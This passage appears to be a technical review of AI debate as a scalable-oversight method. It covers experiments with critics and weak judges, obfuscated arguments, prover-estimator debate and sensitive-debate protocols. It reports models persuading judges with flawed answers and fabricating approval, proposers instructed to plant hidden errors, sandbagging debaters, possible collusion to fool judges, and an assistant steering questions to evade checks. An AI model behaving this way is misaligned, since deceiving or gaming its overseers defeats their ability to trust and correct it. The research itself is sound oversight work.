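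On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the grid puzzles, but on the formal proofs they lowered accuracy while making the proposer win more often. To test whether debate helped only because it used more text, the researchers gave the proposer extra room to think. This helped less than debate on the programming questions and puzzles, but more on the proofs.

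Strengthening the critic through selection brought no significant gain beyond that from an ordinary, prompted critic. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, because focusing on the few strongest critiques left less data to average over. The critics also had no private reasoning, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, by which time the judge had stopped believing them.

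The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N can select only from what a model already sometimes writes, and it can't find a trick on one question and apply it to the next. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write new kinds of output and to reuse tricks that worked. A critic that never changes and the judge together form another fixed procedure, and the quicksort and hash-table attacks showed how much an adversary can gain against one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any unchanging source of reward will eventually find its flaws unless something is added to prevent it. If so, an ordinary critic could be good enough for light selection and still fail over a long training run.

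### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined how judges use a critique before any training. The critic could agree with the proposer. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer keeps explaining its own answer, and with a judge that reads only the solution. The scores below are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how much more accurate the judge was with debate than with consultancy.

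| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 points |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 points |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 points |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | not significant |
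| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | not significant |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In one of the five, gpt-oss on maths, the judge did as well reading only the solution as it did with debate, so the difference arose because consultancy led the judge to accept wrong answers. Rebuttals added almost nothing in any pairing, so the useful part of the debate was the first critique.

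Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge is capable enough to check what the critic writes. The weakest judges summarised the arguments without testing them, or made simple arithmetic mistakes when they tried.

Even the better judges may have checked less than they seemed to. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder questions, which would explain some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues think that much of the benefit came from judges accepting, without checking, what a usually correct critic said. That works only while the critic is honest. Critics trained to win were often wrong about correct solutions, and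 judges believed many of them.

One commenter objected that this was less a debate than a grader with an assistant, since the critic didn't have to disagree. The objection is fair, but that design also makes the study a useful comparison, because it shows how a judge treats a critic that isn't trying to mislead it. People may make better judges than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this contrast in debates where each model had to defend an assigned statement and could not concede.

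### Hidden flaws or persuaded judges

We can't yet tell from this whether language models learned to build obfuscated arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's account of the physics debates, the honest debater knew that an argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. A judge can also be wrong about an argument whose flaw is easy to find, or about one that has no flaw.

Kenton and colleagues published several transcripts that help distinguish these. In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters during the day, numbered in order of arrival. Each new letter goes on top of a pile, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch.

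A proposer trained with the judge alone answered 128. It argued that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, because it is either already typed or in one of k + 1 places in the order. Summing over all possible piles gives 704.

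The proposer followed its answer with made-up approval from the critic and the judge, and called the problem an easy win. The real judge accepted the answer, even though it described letter 9 as coming last and the proposer had put it first. The argument was not obfuscated, and a careful reader can find this flaw in a few minutes.

In another transcript, from debate training, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression. It worked out a lower bound for one quantity, assumed that the quantity could actually reach that bound, and got about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97. The critic caught this subtle flaw, explaining within its 100 words that the quantity couldn't reach the bound, and the judge ruled against the proposer. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often either outcome occurred.

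Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem privately, then planting one subtle error in the visible solution. A proposer that did this would know exactly where the flaw was. Early in training, its attempts were clumsy. In one, it showed that every case it had tried was impossible, then answered 1,024 anyway. Later it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, presumably because correct solutions won more often. The researchers call this a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a habit acquired in training.

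So the clearest failures are cases where judges were persuaded. But these experiments would probably not have revealed an obfuscated argument if there had been one. The solutions were short, and the critic usually had one turn. Nobody broke a disputed claim into smaller claims and then examined one of those in turn, as the physics debaters did. The researchers also didn't measure how often a critic that knew a solution was wrong could locate the error.

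Kenton and colleagues got a suggestive but ambiguous result when they separately trained a critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. This could happen if the critic can recognise wrong solutions without finding their flaws, for example by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. It would then have no specific error to show the judge. But the same pattern would appear if the judge rarely changed its verdict or judged inconsistently, which are the explanations the researchers suggest.

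One of their critics is instructed that if it finds no error, it may have missed one and should direct the judge to the part that most deserves attention. In one transcript, the critic does this vaguely for an entirely correct solution. A critic could have written the same thing about a solution with a real flaw that it couldn't locate. The judges in the physics debates faced the same difficulty.

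As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test directly whether language models build obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a protocol designed to deal with such arguments, but the models settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited weaknesses in their opponent. A direct test would use questions with known answers, long arguments, and a critic that reliably recognises wrong conclusions. Researchers would measure how much work the critic, or a stronger model, needs to find the flaw in arguments from early and late in training. If that work increased while the critic remained just as sure that the conclusion was wrong, the model making the arguments would be learning to obfuscate. The test would also need honest arguments of similar length for comparison, because honest arguments also become harder to check as they get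 longer.

Such a test would also have to ensure that both models were trying to win. Otherwise the debate would not give an accurate signal, because two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to build debaters that underperform on chosen topics, and found that training restored their performance there only slowly.

The absence of obfuscated arguments so far is also weak reassurance because simpler tricks are easier to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that what a model learns from a judge carries over to new problems more easily than what it learns from true answers. They suggest that a judge's errors are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model can therefore learn a trick that works on a judge once and use it on every question, but an obfuscated argument needs new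 material each time. While simple tricks still work, training gives the model little incentive to find anything more elaborate, so obfuscated arguments might first appear when a judge resists those tricks.

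## Prover-estimator debate and its stability condition

An obfuscated argument can work because a debate examines only a small part of a long argument, and the honest debater has to know which part to choose. One way to avoid this problem is to make debaters write down the whole argument first. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules for doing so. Its main example is an AI system that drafts laws and contracts, where every passage has to be correct because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

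### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her work. Where a step depends on human judgment, she predicts what a person would say. Bob reads everything and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob wins if the step is wrong; otherwise Alice wins.

Bob can find the flaw by going through the steps in order, because a person could judge every step and Bob can predict those judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

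People often disagree, so in another version Alice predicts what share of them would say yes. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and wants to exclude any study with a clear flaw. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who see one is close to three quarters. The number of human judgments needed grows with K<sup>2</sup>, where K measures how much small errors in these predictions can change the final answer. Once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps, the debate no longer saves any human judgments.

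The main weakness is the length of the argument. For software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. A version that people could follow may also be far longer than the model's own reasoning. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes a similar point about claims that split repeatedly into smaller parts. With ten parts at each of 12 levels, the judge would need to answer only one question, but the debaters would have to work through about a trillion steps.

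The debaters would write far fewer steps if they expanded only the disputed parts of an argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each of them, so the full version has a million steps. If Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she expands only that one, they need only 2,000. But if the debaters don't know which of the larger steps are true, Alice can obfuscate again.

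*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored a way for Bob to expose such a bluff. If Alice claims to know that a large number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same question about the result. If the copy makes the same claim, Bob can prove it wrong because he knows the factors. This works only if Bob can make problems with known answers that look just like the disputed ones, which is too hard for some kinds of problem. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say it didn't know. According to the reply, nobody knew how to make this version work, but a better protocol was coming.

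### Making the prover find the error

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. In the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the full technical paper, the debate goes as follows:

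1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. On average, this shows whether his new estimates agree with his earlier one. Alice gains if he was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other direction.
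5. Alice picks a subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. Once the current claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the truth and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise with each round, so the judge's decision counts most. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is probably right.

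To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Nine are true and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to pick the false one, and he would fail nine times out of ten. In prover-estimator debate, he can give the main claim a probability of zero and say that exactly one subclaim is false, with all ten equally likely. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and his estimates are consistent.

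Alice now picks a subclaim for the judge to check and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. If she says that 90% is too high, the gains and losses swap, and her average gain is still zero, even though Bob never found the flaw in her argument.

This example also shows why Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If he gave each subclaim a separate 90% chance, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true. That would contradict his estimate of zero for the main claim, and Alice could exploit the difference.

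Alice could also gain if she knew more than Bob. Suppose she knows that the flaw is in one of the first five subclaims. Each of those has only an 80% chance of being true, so if she says that 90% is too high for one of them, she gains 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1 on average. Bob can prevent this only if he knows the same thing and adjusts his estimates.

### Building the estimator

It is easy to see what Bob should say in this example. For other arguments, the proof has to show that he can always give suitable estimates without doing vastly more computation than Alice.

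The proof fixes Alice's strategy and the distribution of questions. Bob begins by giving every combination of answers the same probability. A procedure then looks for a test, built from Alice's abilities, that distinguishes his estimates from the true answers by at least some margin δ, on average over the questions. Alice could use such a test to win rewards. If the procedure finds one, it shifts Bob's estimates to reduce the difference and searches again. This method, called online gradient descent, stops when no such test is left.

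The search ends fairly soon because each shift brings Bob's estimates closer to the truth by at least a minimum amount, and they start only a limited distance away. With q subclaims and a margin of δ, the number of shifts is at most a constant times 2<sup>q</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup>, however hard the subclaims are to settle. For three subclaims and a margin of 0.1, that is 800 times the constant. Bob's final strategy applies the same shifts in order, running Alice a limited number of times for each.

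Nobody could carry out this procedure for a hard question, because every shift uses the true answers. The proof shows that there is a Bob who needs only a reasonable amount of compute, but training would have to find him some other way.

The amount of computation Bob needs grows in proportion to q2<sup>3q</sup>nd<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims Alice splits each claim into, n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels in the argument, and η is how much unearned reward Bob lets Alice collect on average. The factor 2<sup>3q</sup> is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so comparing Bob's computation with Alice's makes sense only when she splits each claim into a few parts.

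### Why honest arguments have to be stable

The protocol also has to reward Alice when she is right. Suppose her claim is true and again depends on ten subclaims, all of which she knows are true. Bob can lie by giving the main claim a probability of zero and saying, as before, that exactly one subclaim is false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent. Alice picks any subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and gains 0.1. Bob was as wrong as possible about the main claim, but he is penalized for an error of only 0.1. If every subclaim depended on ten more, and each of those on another ten, he would be penalized for an error of only 0.001.

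A dishonest Alice with one false subclaim would also have gained 0.1 in nine debates out of ten. The judge would need to see many debates to tell her from an honest Alice.

Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. Suppose that somebody replaces the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, so that each answer, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most ε. Some answers may tend to be wrong together. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, for every ε and every way of choosing the random answers. In symbols, if z stands for the correct answers, z′ for the random ones, and M for the rule that turns answers into a conclusion, stability requires that

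P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε whenever P[z′<sub>i</sub> ≠ z<sub>i</sub>] ≤ ε for every subclaim i.

A claim that is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true has ρ = 10. If one randomly chosen subclaim is false, each has only a 10% chance of being the false one, but the main claim is always false. A claim based on a majority is more stable. Suppose six of nine studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the nine do. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a random pair of the six is wrong, each has a one in three chance of being in the pair, so ρ = 3. For a large number of studies with two thirds in favour, ρ is about 4. ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, which mathematicians had already studied.

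The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, so that Bob loses more when his lie comes to light than he gained from it earlier. The main theorem then has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most η plus 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the share of questions that she answers correctly.

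For example, with one split and ρ set to 2, an honest Alice should earn at least 0.25. In the case with ten true subclaims, Bob's lie left her with 0.1 because that split isn't 2-stable. Setting ρ to 10 would make the guarantee hold, but would lower it to 0.01.

Any split into q subclaims is q-stable, since the conclusion is wrong only if at least one subclaim is wrong. Stability is useful only when ρ is well below q. If Alice bases every claim on a majority of nine subclaims, as in the drug example, and the argument has three levels, the developer needs on the order of 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27, debates to get a useful training signal. If all nine subclaims had to be true each time, the developer would need on the order of 9<sup>3</sup>, or 729, debates, which is the number of claims at the bottom level.

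Soundness doesn't require stability, because the construction of Bob never uses it. However unstable Alice's splits are, Bob can find estimates that she cannot profit from. But if her splits are unstable when she is right, Bob can defeat her with similar doubts. The protocol can therefore reject a claim that both debaters know is true. The paper describes this as erring on the side of safety.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example because they usually need every step to be correct. If a proof splits in half at each of 20 levels, every split has ρ = 2, and these factors multiply to 2<sup>20</sup>. That is also the number of steps at the bottom, so the debate saves nothing. The paper suggests leaving mathematical subclaims to software that checks proofs, and using debate for claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. Debate would probably also have worked poorly for the honest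 but fragile argument about icebergs.

The more studies a majority includes, the more work stability saves compared with checking them all. But in the known construction of Bob, the computation he needs for his estimates grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, and would be infeasible for 99 studies. The paper leaves open how much of that computation is unavoidable.

### The error in the first version

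The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. In the 2025 version of the protocol, Bob could estimate the probability of each subclaim assuming that certain earlier ones were true. The original definition limited changes in these conditional probabilities, while the corrected definition limits changes in marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true taken by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version, found and fixed the mistake.

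A subclaim's probability of being true can change greatly when the other subclaims are assumed to be true. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the tenth has a 90% chance of being true, but no chance if the other nine are true.

The correction also affects how much weight to give some earlier claims about the protocol. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that they had proved that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims at the bottom. The idea is that a majority of independent sources is less likely to be wrong than any one of them. That proof used the definition of stability in use at the time. Even if the proof still holds, somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, and they asked whether a human judge could tell this for as few as three pieces.

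### Average questions and a fixed prover

The soundness result holds on average over a distribution of questions, so Bob's estimates can be badly wrong on some questions, as long as those are rare enough that Alice gains little from them overall. If every question has a stable argument that Alice knows how to give, the paper concludes that training should end with her answering more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where the developer can make ε smaller by using more computation. If ε is 0.001, she could still be wrong on nearly 1 question in 200, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

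Alice chooses which subclaims to debate, and the proof accounts for this by constructing Bob's estimates in each round for the mix of subclaims that her choices produce. The average therefore covers any steering she does within a debate. But the original questions come from a fixed source that she doesn't control.

The paper doesn't discuss a system that can influence those questions, so this example is an inference. An AI research assistant's results might help decide what it works on next. Suppose it wrongly answers every question on one kind of topic, which makes up 1 in 200 questions. If its results lead to that topic so often that it makes up a fifth of the questions, the error rate rises 40-fold, from 0.5% to 20%. The theorem still holds for the old mix of questions, but the overseer now gets a different mix.

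The same theorem would apply to the new mix, but with a different Bob. A developer who keeps training the estimator on the questions that come up might therefore recover the protection after a delay. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how much harm the system can do in the meantime. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* combines debate with continued training, and claims that the combination is good enough "in low-stakes contexts". A guarantee that holds only on average is much less reassuring if a single wrong answer could be disastrous.

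The proof also assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed before anyone builds Bob. It shows that for every Alice there is some Bob who can hold her back, but not that one Bob can hold back every Alice. If further training changes her, she may learn to exploit errors that the old Bob still makes. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Bob, the estimator, has the advantage of responding, which the source of problems had in the theorem by Gutfreund and colleagues because it could respond to a fixed solver. To preserve the estimator's advantage in practice, the paper recommends updating it several times for each update to the prover.

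### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had worked on the physics debates, commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work impressed her. But she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on decomposition. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected it to change, but the July 2026 version has the same title.

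Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice because they might be hard to construct for most claims. She thought her own recipe for constructing them could well fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Second, honest debaters might usually have a short and stable argument available. She thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that learns to translate without ever seeing translated examples, but she also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

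She also hoped for a protocol that could identify when a debate follows the structure of what the debaters know. In such a debate, the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained any flaw. A judge could then trust some long and fragile arguments, because the opponent's failure to find a flaw would be evidence that there wasn't one. Prover-estimator debate doesn't identify these cases, since it treats all unstable arguments alike.

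Irving agreed with her and added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so few people had studied them in detail. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, was less convinced. He asked whether Barnes had already known that obfuscation threatened only completeness. He thought most people familiar with the problem had not known this and should find the result significant. He also asked whether she was concerned that the proof showed only that a small Bob exists, which might be of little practical use.

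Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. In her original post, she had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones. She had never denied that a judge could achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in that post.

Barnes seems to be right on that question, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say in their post that their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. But the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments, because its payoffs discourage them without anybody having to recognise one. A judge who wanted to ignore them would first have to recognise them, and in the physics debates neither the judges nor the honest debaters could reliably do that.

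Pfau proposed studying how often stable arguments exist by asking debaters whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

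### When the prover knows where the flaw is

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes Alice and Bob have the same abilities. In the proof, Bob can run the same functions as Alice, so he can use whatever she would use to find the flaw. For real models, Irving suggested making the two models similar and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she has been given. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, he expects the protection to fail.

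The protocol is therefore better suited to a flaw that nobody can locate than to one that somebody planted. In the CDO example, an estimator would be no better off than the buyer unless it could read the seller's list of lemons and adjust its probabilities. *How to Avoid Debate* criticises debate in general for assuming, perhaps unrealistically, that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful.

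The protocol also can't correct a judge who is consistently wrong. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined people who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice could word her subclaims to exploit this, and Bob would lose whether he followed the judge's bias or contradicted it. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He explained that debate is a shortcut to the answer people would reach by examining the whole argument, so it can't help if that answer is wrong.

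### A test with small models

In an experiment by Guan and Hou (2026), two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model with about a billion parameters, debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, one as the prover and the other as the estimator. Stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge.

Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, much as the theory recommends. But they trained the estimator directly to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims, rather than training it on debate wins and losses.

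Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters also did not improve steadily, although training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In a published transcript from the three-billion version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it was given the passage.

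Guan and Hou describe the result as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn through training. They call the failure structural and say the models' size didn't cause it. The evidence for this is weak. The theory assumes that the prover can split a claim sensibly and answer the parts, and these models apparently couldn't do either. A standard measure of how far training had moved the prover from its starting point also stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou say that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment can't show where the incentives would eventually lead it.

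The experiment also couldn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, because Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation and neither planted hidden flaws nor measured obfuscation. They say the results don't refute the protocol. The results do show that small models can fail long before obfuscation becomes an issue, because the estimator can't learn much from incoherent subclaims. Guan and Hou suggest that future tests first check that the judge's verdicts are reliable and the subclaims make sense, then train the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate. They would test the protocol on long arguments with hidden flaws only after the two models can learn together.

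## Protocols with guarantees for every single claim

Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over a mix of questions, and its estimator may have to change whenever the prover does. In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen described a protocol for the same stable arguments without these limits in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Its guarantee covers each claim separately. Bob now either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her subclaims at random for closer examination, and he no longer estimates probabilities.

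### Checking one paper out of 99

In an example from Li and colleagues, an AI system has carried out a social science study and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Suppose the judge would accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice claims that 66 of the papers meet both conditions. If most of the papers don't, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without first reading any of the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one.

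If Alice claims only 50 papers out of 99, one false subclaim is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick might find it only 1 time in 50. Bob can point this out, and Alice then loses the debate.

The full protocol goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. A simple rule that everyone has agreed on, such as a majority vote, turns these answers into an answer to the claim. Alice loses if it differs from the answer she gave, or if her split isn't clearly a valid one.
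3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d rounds, the judge decides whether Alice's answer to the last subclaim is right. If it is, she wins.

Here Bob only has to understand how Alice's answers combine, whereas the honest debater in the physics debates had to find the flaw. Alice also commits to all her answers before Bob draws, so knowing which ones are false doesn't help her. But prover-estimator debate may fail when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't.

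### Fractional block sensitivity

The sensitivity in step 3 is the fractional block sensitivity of the agreed rule, given Alice's answers. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse the result. When she claims 66 papers, any 17 or more of them form a sensitive block.

Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest possible value of a sum when other sums have to stay within limits. Give each sensitive block B a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the blocks can have:

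maximise Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where Σ<sub>B containing i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same solution. In this one, each subclaim i gets a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that the subclaims in every sensitive block weigh at least 1 in total. The aim is to make the total weight as small as possible:

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>, where Σ<sub>i in B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

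Bob uses the dual to decide how often to draw each subclaim. If Alice is wrong about the main claim, the subclaims she is wrong about form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse her result. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1. If Bob draws each subclaim with probability t<sub>i</sub> divided by the total weight, his chance of drawing a false one is at least 1 divided by the total weight, and so at least 1/ρ.

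For the majority of 99 papers, each paper that Alice counts in favour gets the same weight and the rest get none. With 66 papers, the weight is 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Papers Alice claims | False ones needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
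| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

The weights can also be uneven. Suppose the assumption also requires that the study's data are genuine. An error in that subclaim alone can overturn the result, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total rises from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob would then check the data about a fifth of the time, compared with 1% if he chose evenly among all 100 subclaims.

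If the limit is 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. She can't get around this by exaggerating. If 50 papers support her and she claims 66, 16 of her subclaims are false, and Bob picks one of these 24% of the time. That is nearly as often as if she were wrong about the majority. An honest Alice will therefore lose when the evidence is close, even though her claim is true.

Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction. They argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and fails if any one judgment is wrong. But the honest argument about icebergs was also fragile, and so are most mathematical proofs. Sometimes Alice could defend a vaguer claim instead. If 50 papers support the assumption, the claim that between 40 and 60 do has a sensitivity of 9 instead of 50, because it fails only if the judgments of at least 11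 papers are wrong in the same direction.

For a majority, Bob needs only simple arithmetic. With a complicated rule, the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, and solving the linear program might take him a long time.

### What the guarantee adds

If the sensitivity is at most 4 in each of three rounds, an Alice whose claim is wrong loses on average at least 1 debate in 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64. After 293 debates, there is at least a 99% chance that she has been caught. Each debate needs one human judgment, whereas the full argument has 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, subclaims at the bottom level. An honest Alice must answer 99 subclaims in each round, or 297 per debate.

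This is a worst-case guarantee, because it holds for every question and every strategy that Alice might use. The AI research assistant from the previous section could gain nothing by steering its work towards a topic on which it was always wrong, since every wrong answer has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is each one's best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins if she can answer every subclaim correctly. Bob can use the same procedure against every Alice, so he doesn't need retraining when she changes. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but they didn't run any experiments.

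### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better for the same argument if it can consult human judgment only as a black box, by asking questions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, a checker that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 52 questions.

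The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one level and 50 supporting papers out of 99. An overseer who can check any ten papers she likes will check each of the 50 with an average probability of at most 20%, so there is at least one that she checks no more than 20% of the time. If that paper were false and everything else stayed the same, the correct verdict would change, but at least 80% of the time her checks would give exactly the same results, so she can't be reliably right in both cases. The general proof finds a sensitive block that the overseer rarely checks and reverses the true answers in it.

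The proof applies even when the overseer has an honest Bob and can see the whole argument. It counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge examines a single step but Bob must go through all of them.

When every subclaim has to be true, the bound is close to the size of the argument. The proof from the previous section that splits in half at each of 20 levels has about a million steps, and its bound is about 839,000 questions. The protocol therefore handles obfuscated arguments by rejecting fragile ones, and the lower bound shows that better rules couldn't make it safe to accept fragile arguments.

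A protocol might avoid the bound by looking inside the black box. Some classical proof systems do this with ordinary computations, but doing it with human judgment would require something like the source code of that judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether some other assumption might help. The bound wouldn't strictly apply to a neural network trained to imitate a human judge, because anyone with a copy of the network can read its contents. But a proof about the network would inherit every mistake in the imitation.

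### Checking without a second debater

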